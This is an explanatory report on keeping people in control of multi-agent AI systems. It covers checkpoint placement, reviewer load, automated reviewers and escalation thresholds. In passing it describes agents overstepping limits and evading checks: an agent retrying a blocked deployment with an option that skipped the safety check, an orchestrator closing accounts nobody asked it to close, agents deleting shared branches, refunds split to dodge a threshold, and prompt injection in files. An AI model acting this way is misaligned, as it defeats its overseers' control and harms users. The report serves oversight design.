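# Human-in-the-loop control of multi-agent AI systems: decision checkpoints, override rates and cognitive load

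## What it means to keep a person in control of several agents

In human-in-the-loop control, an automated system does most of the work and a person decides at chosen points whether and how the work continues. Pilots and chemical plant operators have worked this way for decades. People are discussing it again because organisations now use AI systems that run commands, send messages and move money, and often set several of them to work on one task. The people responsible for the task may approve, change or stop what the systems propose. Whether this gives them control depends on where their decisions fall in the work, how many decisions they face, and what they know when they make them.

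### One job done by several agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal someone has set. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), adds that agents have some independence in planning and deciding, and that their tools and permissions determine what they can do. For example, an agent can damage a customer database if it has write access, but not if it can only read the data.

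In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the AI company Anthropic describes a user asking for the names of all board members of the companies in the information technology section of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A single agent, searching for one thing after another, failed to find the answer. In the multi-agent version, a lead agent draws up a plan, saves it, and divides the search among other agents, typically three to five at a time, which work in parallel and send back summaries of what they find. The lead agent combines these summaries, decides whether to search further, and passes the finished text to another agent, which adds the citations.

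The lead agent here is an orchestrator, which divides the work among other agents, called subagents. Orchestrators are common, but not every system has one. IMDA also describes agents that work in a fixed sequence, each taking the previous one's output, and "swarms" of agents that work at the same time and pass tasks among themselves as needed. In all of these arrangements, the point at which one agent passes a task or a result to another is called a handoff.

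Much can go wrong at a handoff because a subagent has only the information it receives about the wider job. Anthropic's engineers found that a subagent needs an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. When the lead agent in their system gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Models have improved since then, but subagents still depend on the information they receive. The lead agent also could not steer its subagents while they worked, so a misunderstanding went uncorrected until the results came back.

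A misdirected search wastes time and money but does little other harm. A consequential action, such as paying a refund, deleting records or writing to a customer, has effects that reach beyond the agents' own workspace and are costly or hard to undo. For such actions, an organisation has reason to set up a checkpoint, where a person, called the reviewer, decides whether and how the work continues.

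### Before, during or after the action

Suppose a subagent is about to refund a customer 900 euros. If a person is in the loop, the agent can't send the money until a reviewer approves the payment. If a person is on the loop, the agent pays without waiting for approval, while someone watches and can step in. According to the software company Red Hat, that person usually watches through alerts or a dashboard. With review after the fact, the agent pays and someone examines the payment later, perhaps as part of a sample.

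Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, where the phrase can mean no more than labelling data or giving feedback. A company that advertises a human in the loop may therefore mean any of several things. The narrow sense, in which a person must approve an action before it happens, is the useful one here because it makes clear that the work waits if the reviewer does nothing, whereas it would go ahead if the person were only on the loop.

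So a person on the loop has to notice a problem in time to stop it. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for anyone to detect and prevent an unauthorised action before it does harm. Stopping an agent can also be difficult. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that a kill-switch set to respond to certain events works only if someone foresaw those events, and that a rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to. There may be no such state once a letter has reached a customer. An interruption occurs when a person stops a running agent without a request from it, whereas an override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change something that the agents submitted for approval.

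The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, since the person can still act before the system's output takes effect. That is true for a deletion with no backup, but less clearly so for a meeting booked on the wrong day, which anyone can move. Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that oversight over days or weeks works on aggregate data and can pick up patterns, such as unequal treatment of different groups, that no single decision reveals. IMDA lists levels of human involvement from approval of every action, through approval at significant or critical steps, to observation with an audit afterwards. Organisations can use different levels for different actions within one system.

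### What several agents change

A single agent sends the reviewer one request at a time and waits for an answer before continuing, but subagents that run in parallel can send requests simultaneously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps reassigning tasks as the condition of military units changes. The system's output determines how many items each officer must watch, regardless of how many officers there are, and each officer has the least time when the most is happening. Similar queues are ordinary outside this scenario. If five subagents finish at about the same moment, either the fifth request waits for the other four or the reviewer hurries.

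The reviewer also sees less of the overall work. Gaube and colleagues report that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems, and dividing work among agents scatters them by design. Each subagent works from its own material and passes on a summary. In an example from IMDA, a supply-chain agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps order too much or too little stock based on it. A reviewer who sees only the order and the figure finds that they agree. Richard and colleagues observe that an error can seem more credible with each agent that relays it.

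Adding reviewers shortens the queue, but if they divide the actions among themselves, each sees even less of the whole. It can also make it less clear who is answerable. When Gaube and colleagues used their framework to document a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffused between the two.

A harder problem arises when agents' outputs are each valid alone but contradict one another, which Richard and colleagues call joint inconsistency. In their example, an orchestrator gives supply, strike and intelligence-collection planning to separate subagents. Each returns a valid plan, but the plans may assume different force positions and timetables, and the contradiction appears only when somebody puts them together. A reviewer who correctly judges each plan separately will approve all three. Human staff used to check one another's assumptions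 as they coordinated their plans. When the orchestrator takes over the coordination, that check disappears without anyone having decided to remove it.

IMDA gives a civilian example in which a customer-support agent grants refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. This conflict is visible because one agent blocks the other. When no agent blocks another, reviewing single actions more carefully will not help, and somebody has to examine the combined result. It is unclear how often such conflicts occur in practice. Richard and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scenario, and IMDA says researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems bring risks of a different kind.

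### What research on automation already knew

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and intervenes when necessary, while the system handles the moment-to-moment work. The term is associated with the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Gaube and colleagues draw on his work when they name monitoring and intervention as the two basic processes of oversight. Both a control-room operator and an office worker running five agents are supervisors in this sense.

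Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which takes most of its examples from process plants, explains why supervising automation is harder than it looks. Designers may automate because they think the operator is unreliable, yet they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's skills then fade from lack of use, even though taking over when the automation fails requires more skill than average, because something unusual is probably wrong. Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does little to help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

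Bainbridge concluded that a person monitoring a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more into account. The person then cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate, it is hard to see why human judgement should decide what is acceptable.

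This applies only partly to AI agents. The argument about checking assumes that designers can specify decisions completely, but many of an agent's decisions can't be specified that way. Whether a complaint deserves a refund, for example, may depend on information about the customer or the company's wishes that the reviewer has and the agent lacks. In such cases the reviewer's judgement is a real check. The points about skill and attention don't depend on this assumption. Mitchell and colleagues argue that they apply directly to agents, because long use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires. However, their paper is a position paper, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

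One thing the supervisor loses is situation awareness, which Mitchell and colleagues define as perceiving and comprehending the relevant state of one's surroundings. Richard and colleagues note that a supervisor also needs some idea of what the system will do next and where its competence ends. Such awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer called away from other work by an agent's request has no such preparation. The loss is easy to overlook because, according to earlier research that Richard and colleagues report, more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, even though it reduces situation awareness and makes recovery worse when the automation fails.

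Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's proposal without enough checking. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested classifications. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even though they had the image in front of them and the training to read it. Experienced radiologists were affected too. People who review agents' requests are subject to the same bias, and a long run of requests may also cause approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention to each request.

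### When a decision counts as control

A reviewer's decision counts as control only if the reviewer has evidence about the proposed action and its context, the competence and time to judge that evidence, and the authority to refuse. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act also requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority.

In a Polish case described by the EDPS, all of these were weak at once. Between 2014 and 2019 the country's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers at the job centres were formally humans in the loop, because they could override the algorithm. But the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess, and the advisers had too little training, no clear guidance on when to override and too much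 other work. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Even a reviewer with all four may not use them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes a different set of conditions. It holds that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (roughly, adequate knowledge of the situation), self-control and "fitting intentions", which means wanting to do the job properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that this last condition matters in practice. From 2016 to 2019 the scheme matched tax data against the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and it issued debt notices where the two differed. By the EDPS's account, staff had the power and the understanding, at least in theory, to override a notice. But their managers set targets for the number of notices, and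 many employees passed them without proper review. An organisation's targets can therefore undermine the authority its rules grant, so anyone judging whether reviewers are in control has to look at both.

### An invented working day

In this invented example, a company uses an orchestrator and several subagents for customer service. In an eight-hour day, the agents propose 400 consequential actions (refunds, account changes and letters to customers), of which 8, or 2%, should be stopped.

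If the proposals arrive evenly, at 50 an hour, a single reviewer who examines all of them without a break has 72 seconds to open each request, find the evidence, judge it and record a decision. Parallel subagents do not space their requests evenly, so at busy times the reviewer has less time for each one. On average, one of the 50 proposals each hour is bad.

A reviewer who approves all 400 proposals will be right 98% of the time but will stop none of the 8 that are wrong. The reviewer will also find that the agents are nearly always right, which is a good reason to trust them in general but a poor reason to approve a particular proposal. Some of the 8 may not look wrong. Two subagents might each propose a refund for the same complaint, both within the rules, and a reviewer who sees only one proposal has no reason to refuse it.

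The example stipulates one thing that no company knows about its own agents, namely how many of the day's proposals ought to be stopped.

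## Where to place the human checkpoints

A company that does not know which 8 of its 400 daily actions are bad can still decide where in the work a person should review them. The six possible checkpoints are the plan, the handoff to a subagent, the single action, the result a subagent returns, the combined output, and the final release. At the start, a reviewer can still prevent any damage but has little information to judge by. By the end, the reviewer can read the finished work, but some of the damage may already have happened.

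### From the plan to the release

The orchestrator proposes a plan for the whole job before any subagent starts. A reviewer can see from the plan how the orchestrator has interpreted the task and catch a misreading, such as a plan to close customers' accounts when the manager wanted their complaints closed. The plan does not yet name any customers, so the reviewer cannot catch a refund to the wrong one. All the agents have to wait for the decision, but only once.

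Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode of this kind. The agent can read files and explore, but in ordinary sessions it cannot edit anything until the user approves its plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user can also rewrite the plan or send it back. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When approving a plan, the user can either keep human approval for every edit or choose an option that normally switches the session to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and allows or blocks them in the user's place. A user who approves a plan may therefore also be giving up the later checkpoints.

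Some evidence suggests that errors start early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read the full records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its earliest fault. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure usually became visible much later. This favours early checkpoints, but only 37 of the 95 faults arose while agents were setting the scope of the task or deciding what to do. Another 34 arose while they were carrying out steps, so a review of the plan would not have revealed them. The sample also contains only failed runs, mostly on question-answering tasks, so it can't be used to estimate how many good plans a reviewer would delay.

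At the handoff, the reviewer reads the orchestrator's instruction to one subagent, along with the tools and permissions that go with it. These are more concrete than the plan, so the reviewer can notice that the task has grown, that a limit is missing, or that a subagent meant only to look things up has permission to change them. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* notes that each subagent can have its own permissions, so a research subagent can be limited to read-only access. The review delays one subagent while the others continue, but an orchestrator that delegates often will produce a steady stream of review requests.

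A checkpoint on each individual action shows the reviewer the exact command, amount or recipient, and is the last chance to stop that action before it takes effect. The reviewer sees little of the surrounding context, so they may still approve a duplicate refund. Each review is short, but reviewing all 400 of the company's actions would take one person a full day.

When a subagent returns its result, it is too late to prevent what the subagent has already done, but a reviewer can still keep an error from spreading to the agents that will build on that result. How well this works depends on what the reviewer sees. A Claude Code subagent passes back only what is relevant to its task, and the material it leaves out often contains evidence of the error. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in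 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A human reviewer might have acted on it if given the action log, but probably not if given only a tidy summary.

A reviewer who sees the subagents' combined output can spot inconsistencies between the parts without having to remember work from an hour earlier. But the reviewer has to wait for the slowest part. If four subagents finish within five minutes and the fifth takes forty, nobody can compare all five until forty minutes have passed. The checkpoint also prevents harm only if the subagents have prepared their actions without carrying them out. If they have already paid the refunds, the reviewer finds a double payment only after the money has gone out. Richard and colleagues point out that delegation between agents shortens the time between a failure and its consequences, which is a reason to hold actions for review and not to rely on stopping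 them once they have started.

Final release is when work leaves the company's control, such as when letters go out, a payment run starts or new software goes live. The reviewer can check the finished version and its destination together. The destination matters because sending code to a public repository may be a leak even if sending it to a private one is routine. Anthropic now has its automated reviewer check which kind of repository will receive the code. Stopping a release is easy, but if the fault lies in the plan, the company has to redo most of the work. The review may add no delay where releases follow a timetable, for example when letters would have waited for the afternoon post anyway.

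### How a handoff can make a task look authorised

Suppose a manager tells the orchestrator to deal with the overdue complaints. The orchestrator decides to close the accounts of the twelve customers who complain most, which the manager never asked for, and explicitly tells a subagent to do it. The subagent never receives the manager's request, and the orchestrator's instruction appears where a user's message normally would. Anyone who compares the subagent's actions with its instructions will find that they match.

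Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this problem affects the automated reviewer. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, unlike actions the user asked for. This rule fails inside a subagent, because the orchestrator's choices arrive there in the form of a user's request.

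Anthropic therefore runs the automated reviewer at both delegation and return. At delegation, the reviewer examines the task before the subagent starts, while the task can still be recognised as coming from an agent, and can deny the handoff. At return, it reviews the subagent's full history, because a subagent that began with a legitimate task may have read a file or web page containing planted instructions (prompt injection). If the return check finds something suspicious, the system puts a security warning in front of the results before passing them to the orchestrator.

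It makes sense for the return check to be weaker than the handoff check. Denying a handoff prevents everything that would have followed, but discarding a result doesn't undo the actions that produced it, and the result may still be useful. However, the return check's warning goes to another model, which may not act on it. A company that wants a person to decide at this point has to send the warning to a person and keep the result out of the combined output until they answer.

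Some multi-agent systems have no orchestrator, and agents that work as a team can pass each other tasks in ordinary messages. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code in auto mode also review each message between agents before delivering it.

A company can also limit delegation in advance. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written specification that sets which kinds of subagent an agent may start, how many, with what permissions, and how many levels deep the delegation may go. In the sample specification, a coordinator may start three subagents and delegate to a depth of two. The orchestrator cannot loosen these limits, because a separate, deterministic check compares its requests with the specification. A reviewer cannot tell from the limits whether a particular task is authorised, but they reduce the number of handoffs that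 somebody has to examine.

### Choosing a place for each action

Nobody could staff all six checkpoints for all 400 actions, and most of the actions don't need them. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Can someone restore the state that existed before the action, and for how long?
2. If the action is wrong, how much harm does it do, and to how many people?
3. Did the user ask for this action on this particular target, or did an agent fill in part of that?
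4. If a person looks only afterwards, will they find the error while someone can still repair the damage?

Anthropic's rules and tests for Claude Code draw on the same considerations. When Anthropic graded real sessions for harm, it used a scale from 0, for a fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database rated a 7. The scale combines reversibility and size, but it is better to assess them separately when placing checkpoints. A mistaken refund of 12 euros won't be recovered, but it is too small to justify a stop. A wrong price on a website is easy to correct, but it can cost a lot of money before anyone corrects it.

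The question of authorisation comes from incidents in which users requested an action but didn't specify its target. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Claude Code lets agents edit files inside the project without consulting the automated reviewer because people can review those edits later in the version history.

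A person needs to approve an action beforehand if it is irreversible and would do serious harm if wrong. If the user has already named that exact action and target, they have given that approval, and asking again adds little unless the facts have changed. Anthropic makes an exception in its auto mode for sending code or secrets to outsiders. The automated reviewer is built never to approve this, so a user who wants it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An action can run without approval if the harm would be small, or if someone can reverse it and a later review would come in time to do so.

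A sensible rule is to put the checkpoint at the earliest point where the error would be visible, provided that this comes before the error has any effect. A reviewer can spot an ambiguous task in the plan, but can spot a contradiction between two subagents only after both have finished.

The table applies this to six of the invented company's actions. The user here is the manager who set the agents to work. A customer's email is material the agents work on, so a customer can request a refund but cannot authorise one.

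| Proposed action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Did the manager authorise it? | Would later review repair it? | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 12 euros for a late parcel | Not in practice | Very small | Yes, under a standing rule | No, but it would show whether the rule works | Nowhere beforehand; a sample afterwards |
| Refund 900 euros for a faulty machine | Only if the customer pays it back | Moderate | Refunds in general, but not this one | Uncertain | Single action |
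| Change a delivery address at the customer's request | Yes, until the next parcel leaves | A lost or stolen parcel | Yes | Yes, if it comes before dispatch | Afterwards, on the same day |
| Delete the account of a customer who wrote "please cancel" | No | Serious for that customer | Unclear | No | Handoff, then single action |
| Send one customer a letter refusing a complaint | No, though a correction can follow | Moderate | Yes | Partly | Combined output |
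| Send 300 customers a letter about new return terms | No | Small for each, larger in total | The letter, but not the list of recipients | Partly, with a second letter | Plan, then final release |

When a person reviews an action matters as much as the review itself. If a customer's request could mean either cancelling an order or deleting an account, and the orchestrator tells a subagent to delete account 4417, the reviewer asked to approve the deletion sees a precise instruction that the subagent is following correctly, with no sign that the request was ambiguous. A person therefore has to see the customer's own words when the orchestrator hands the task to the subagent. Even if the customer did mean the account, the deletion still needs its own approval, because the subagent could pick the wrong record and nobody could restore it.

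The refusal letter raises no such doubt, and a reviewer who read it alone would probably approve it. That becomes a problem if another subagent is granting a refund for the same complaint. For the mass letter, the reviewer should settle who receives it at the plan stage, before a subagent writes 300 versions, and check the final text against the final list at release.

Another company could reasonably fill in the table differently. If thieves often take over its customers' accounts, an address change is the step before a theft, and the company may want a person to approve the change before it takes effect.

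### How a pause works

A checkpoint requires the system to stop mid-task and resume, perhaps hours later and on a different machine. LangChain's *Interrupts* documents a function for this in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a run reaches the pause, LangGraph saves its state under an identifier, sends the details of the proposed action to the reviewer's screen, and waits. When the reviewer's answer comes back with the same identifier, the run resumes from the saved state. In LangChain's example of an email tool, the reviewer sees the recipient, subject and text, and can approve the message, change it or cancel it. When several parallel branches pause together, each request has its own ID so that each answer reaches the right branch.

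When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it restarts the step containing the pause from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If that step first sends the customer an acknowledgement and then asks for approval of the refund, the customer gets two acknowledgements. Putting anything with an outside effect after the pause, or in a step of its own, prevents this.

Payments need even more care. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that in current frameworks an agent restored from a saved state can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Ordinary software guards against this by attaching a key to each request so the bank can recognise and ignore a repeat. But an agent's model may write the repeated request slightly differently, and then a key derived from the original no longer matches.

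If the model composes a refund request again after a reviewer approves it, the company may pay a different refund from the one approved. The safe course is to store the request exactly as the reviewer saw it, including the amount, account and message, and to carry out that stored version. Any change needs a new decision. Software must also check whether an earlier approval covers a proposed action, and Luo and Leon-Garcia assign this check to the layer through which all the agents' actions pass. The check is hard when the approval is in ordinary language. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its automated reviewer had let through and found that in most cases the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly took some earlier, vaguer consent as covering the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a set of code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared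 history.

An approval can match its request and still be out of date. Suppose a subagent asks at 11:05 to refund 900 euros and the reviewer approves at 11:40. By then, the customer may have withdrawn the complaint, or another subagent may have already issued the refund. So immediately before paying, the system should recheck the facts behind the decision, such as the state of the order and any other refunds for it. If they have changed, the request goes back to the reviewer with the changes marked. Claude Code similarly gives its automated reviewer the current state of the repository before the reviewer decides whether to allow a command that could discard unsaved work. LangGraph can check that an answer has the right form, but this doesn't show whether the answer is still current.

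Systems differ in what they do when a human reviewer doesn't respond. LangGraph waits indefinitely, which prevents the action but also keeps the customer waiting while the information behind the decision goes out of date. Claude Code does not wait when it runs unattended. If its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, it ends the run, whereas it would normally ask the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also has a mode that never prompts and denies any call that would need approval.

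A company could also let the action go ahead when time runs out, but that changes the reviewer's role from in the loop to on the loop. For the refund or the deletion, a timeout should mean refusal or a transfer to a second reviewer. Sometimes delay does more harm than acting, as when an agent wants to freeze an account that a thief seems to have taken over. Because a freeze is easy to lift, by the criteria above it could run at once and go to a person afterwards.

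While a request waits for review, other agents can continue work that does not depend on the decision. If a refund is pending, for example, they can still process address changes for other customers. The subagent that writes to the customer about the refund may draft its letter but must not send it until the refund is approved. The system must record which work depends on which pending decision, so that the orchestrator can find and discard the draft if the reviewer refuses the refund.

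A reviewer's refusal also has to stop the agent from reaching the same outcome another way. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent whose command to deploy software failed a safety check, and which then tried again with an option that skipped the check. A refusal that covers only the exact wording of a request invites this, so the agent needs to know which outcome the reviewer has ruled out. Returning to the last saved state and starting again is not always enough either. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

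### What deployed systems do

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. In 15 of them, a person approves at least some actions while the agent is running. Most of these products ask for approval of single commands or calls. A few ask about larger units of work. For example, Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of its pull request, the finished set of code changes it proposes to merge. Other products ask before an agent goes beyond the files or network addresses it can already access. Wang, Li and Tian also list approvals for batches of related actions and for file changes, but none for handoffs between agents.

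How much the reviewer sees depends heavily on where the checkpoint is placed. A plan or a before-and-after comparison of a file gives the reviewer something to judge. Requests to approve a single command often show only the command, and in some products they include almost no information about the action. These requests are the most common checkpoint and provide the least information. Many products add an "always allow" button, which creates an approval with no expiry date. Wang, Li and Tian found that permissions in most products can widen during a session but not narrow again, so an approval given for one command may still apply during a different task hours later. Their counts show which products offer a mechanism but not how often people use it, and the documentation may be incomplete.

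*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 described systems in production or in a pilot. Among the 60 systems with data on human intervention, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one system that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the agent has discretion only within each stage.

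Step counts are a rough measure of control, because a single step that deletes files can matter more than ten that only read them. What people did when they intervened is more informative. In several of the interviewed teams, the agent only recommended an action and an expert approved it or carried it out, so the checkpoint came before the action took effect.

The survey also suggests that many organisations can tolerate the delay. Of 53 systems, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had systems that could work in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. A batch is a natural place to check the combined output, since it is already waiting. Voice agents cannot wait for a check because they have to answer at the speed of conversation. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and offer their results as evidence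 of how teams approach the problem, not as fixed rates for the industry.

Practice has shifted since both surveys. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, so by default an automated reviewer now makes many of the decisions about single actions that users of those plans used to make. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to Anthropic, two customers, Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, let agents run by themselves in this mode, at Nuro often overnight, and engineers review the finished pull requests. This moves the human checkpoint from the single action towards the release, which suits work whose effects are all in the finished product. A pull request shows every line of code the agent changed, but not a file the agent deleted from cloud storage or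 data it sent somewhere else.

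## Deciding which actions reach a person

The placement of a checkpoint determines where in the work a person can step in, but not how often. If every refund, deletion and letter that passes the checkpoint goes to the reviewer, the queue may be no shorter than before. So a company also has to choose which actions to escalate to a person and which to let run. It can write fixed rules, give each action a risk score, rely on the agents to ask for help, pick actions at random, or leave the choice to an automated reviewer like the one in Claude Code.

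### Rules, scores, requests for help and samples

Fixed rules select actions for review by type. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which rules that forbid an action apply first, then rules that allow one, and any action that neither covers goes to a person. Rules are easy to apply and predictable, but their usefulness depends heavily on how finely they distinguish between actions. A rule that escalates all deletions fills the queue with requests to delete temporary files, while a separate rule for every kind of file needs constant upkeep. Rules also miss cases their author did not foresee. If only refunds above 100 euros go to a person, an agent can refund 900 euros in ten parts of 90 without review.

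Users who write their own rules often make them very broad. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, and an agent allowed to run any Python program can do nearly anything.

A system can give each action a risk score and send only those above a threshold to a person. Among the products that Wang, Li and Tian surveyed, the code editor Cursor works this way, whereas users of GitHub's Copilot CLI list the tools to allow or deny. A score can consider the amount, the recipient and the wording of the request together, which a list of rules does badly, but its errors can be harder to predict.

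An agent has more information about its task than most outside filters, which is a reason to let it decide when to ask a person. *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 scenarios for testing such decisions, distinguishes asking for a missing fact, as when an agent finds two files with the same name, from asking for permission, which an agent may need before it permanently deletes a file. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and the majority label was to act in 69 of them and to ask for approval in 71. On these scenarios, an agent that always asked would be wrong about as often as one that never asked.

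*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a running estimate of its chance of success and hands over, in this case to a stronger model, once the expected benefit is large enough. The estimates must be calibrated, so that about 80% of the tasks the agent rates at 80% succeed. Whether the signals from current models are that good remains open, and failed runs give some reason for doubt. An agent has no reason to ask about a mistake it has not detected, and in the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, a deviation was flagged in only 31%. No response removed the resulting error.

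Random sampling is a poor way to stop bad actions. If the invented company's reviewer checks a random 40 of the day's 400 actions, the sample will contain on average 0.8 of the 8 bad ones. But sampling can test the other methods, which show the reviewer only the actions they flag. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes the same difficulty for systems that learn from their reviewers, which get feedback only on the cases they send. The obvious remedy is to review a sample of the actions that ran unreviewed.

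Designers often combine several of these methods so that meeting any one condition sends an action to a person. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) escalates an action if its estimated chance of success is too low, if it is irreversible, or if it costs more than a set limit. Each added condition can only lengthen the queue, and the rule doesn't account for how many requests the reviewer can handle.

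### When an escalation is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a proposed action should be stopped, M the cost if it runs anyway, and F the cost of escalating an action that was fine. Suppose for the moment that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Letting the action run then costs p × M on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × F. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

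In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless escalation, 5 to missing an action that merely needed approval, and 50 to missing one that someone should have blocked. With a penalty of 5, escalating is the better choice once p exceeds one in six, or about 17%. With a penalty of 50, the threshold falls to about 2%. This is also the share of bad actions in the invented company's day, so if every missed bad action carried a penalty of 50 and the company knew nothing else about an action, it would hardly matter whether it escalated the action or let it run.

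Of course, reviewers do make mistakes. If the reviewer stops only a share c of the bad actions, and every review costs R whatever its result, then escalation pays only when

p × c × M > R, or equivalently p > R / (c × M).

With M at 50 and R at 1, the threshold is 2.7% for a reviewer who catches 75% of bad actions, and 10% for one who catches 20%. A worse reviewer is therefore a reason to escalate fewer actions, because an escalation that the reviewer approves automatically takes time and prevents nothing.

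Nobody knows p for a real action, and many risk scores are not probabilities. In practice, a company can score past actions that someone has labelled, count the missed dangers and needless escalations at different thresholds, and pick the threshold with the lowest total cost. How good that threshold is depends on the accuracy of the labels and the costs assigned to each kind of error. Turan's ratio of 50 to 1 is a choice, and a smaller ratio would favour letting more actions run.

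### Sending 60 actions instead of 400

Suppose the invented company's reviewer looks at all 400 actions, at 72 seconds each, and catches 20% of the bad ones. That stops 1.6 of the 8 bad actions. Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer only 60 actions, 7 of them bad. The reviewer has eight minutes for each and catches 75% of the bad ones, which stops 5.25. One bad action runs without anyone seeing it, and the reviewer misses another 1.75, but the company still stops more than three times as many.

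The table adds the costs, with 50 for each bad action that runs and 1 for each needless escalation.

| Arrangement | Bad actions stopped | Bad actions that run | Needless escalations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 8 | 0 | 400 |
| Review of all 400, catch rate 20% | 1.6 | 6.4 | 392 | 712 |
| Review of 60, catch rate 75% | 5.25 | 2.75 | 53 | 190.5 |

With harm and time valued this way, full review by an inattentive reviewer is worse than no review, because it prevents 80 units of harm but takes 392 units of people's time.

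The filter stops more bad actions than full review if its reviewer catches more than about 23% of the bad actions that arrive, since 1.6 divided by 7 is 0.229. That threshold is low, but if the reviewer caught the same share under both arrangements, full review would stop more, because it covers 8 bad actions and the filter covers 7. The filter's advantage depends entirely on the assumption that people review more carefully when they have fewer requests and more time.

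Experiments make the two catch rates plausible but do not establish them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants stopped 45% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt and about 76% when they saw the fullest display. However, half of the requests they judged were unsafe, compared with 12% of the 60 actions the filter sends for review, and people who rarely see an unsafe request may check less carefully. The 20% figure is not especially pessimistic, since paid testers in an Anthropic experiment caught only about 14% of planted dangerous commands. Participants who saw the fullest display also refused about 14% of legitimate requests, and at that rate the company's reviewer would refuse seven or eight good actions a day.

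The example also assumes a good filter. If the filter sent the reviewer only 2 of the 8 bad actions, even a perfect reviewer could stop at most 2. The company would not notice this from the reviewer's decisions, because nobody would have reviewed the other 6. In the original example, 340 actions go unreviewed and one of them is bad, so a random check of 34 of them a day would find it about one day in ten.

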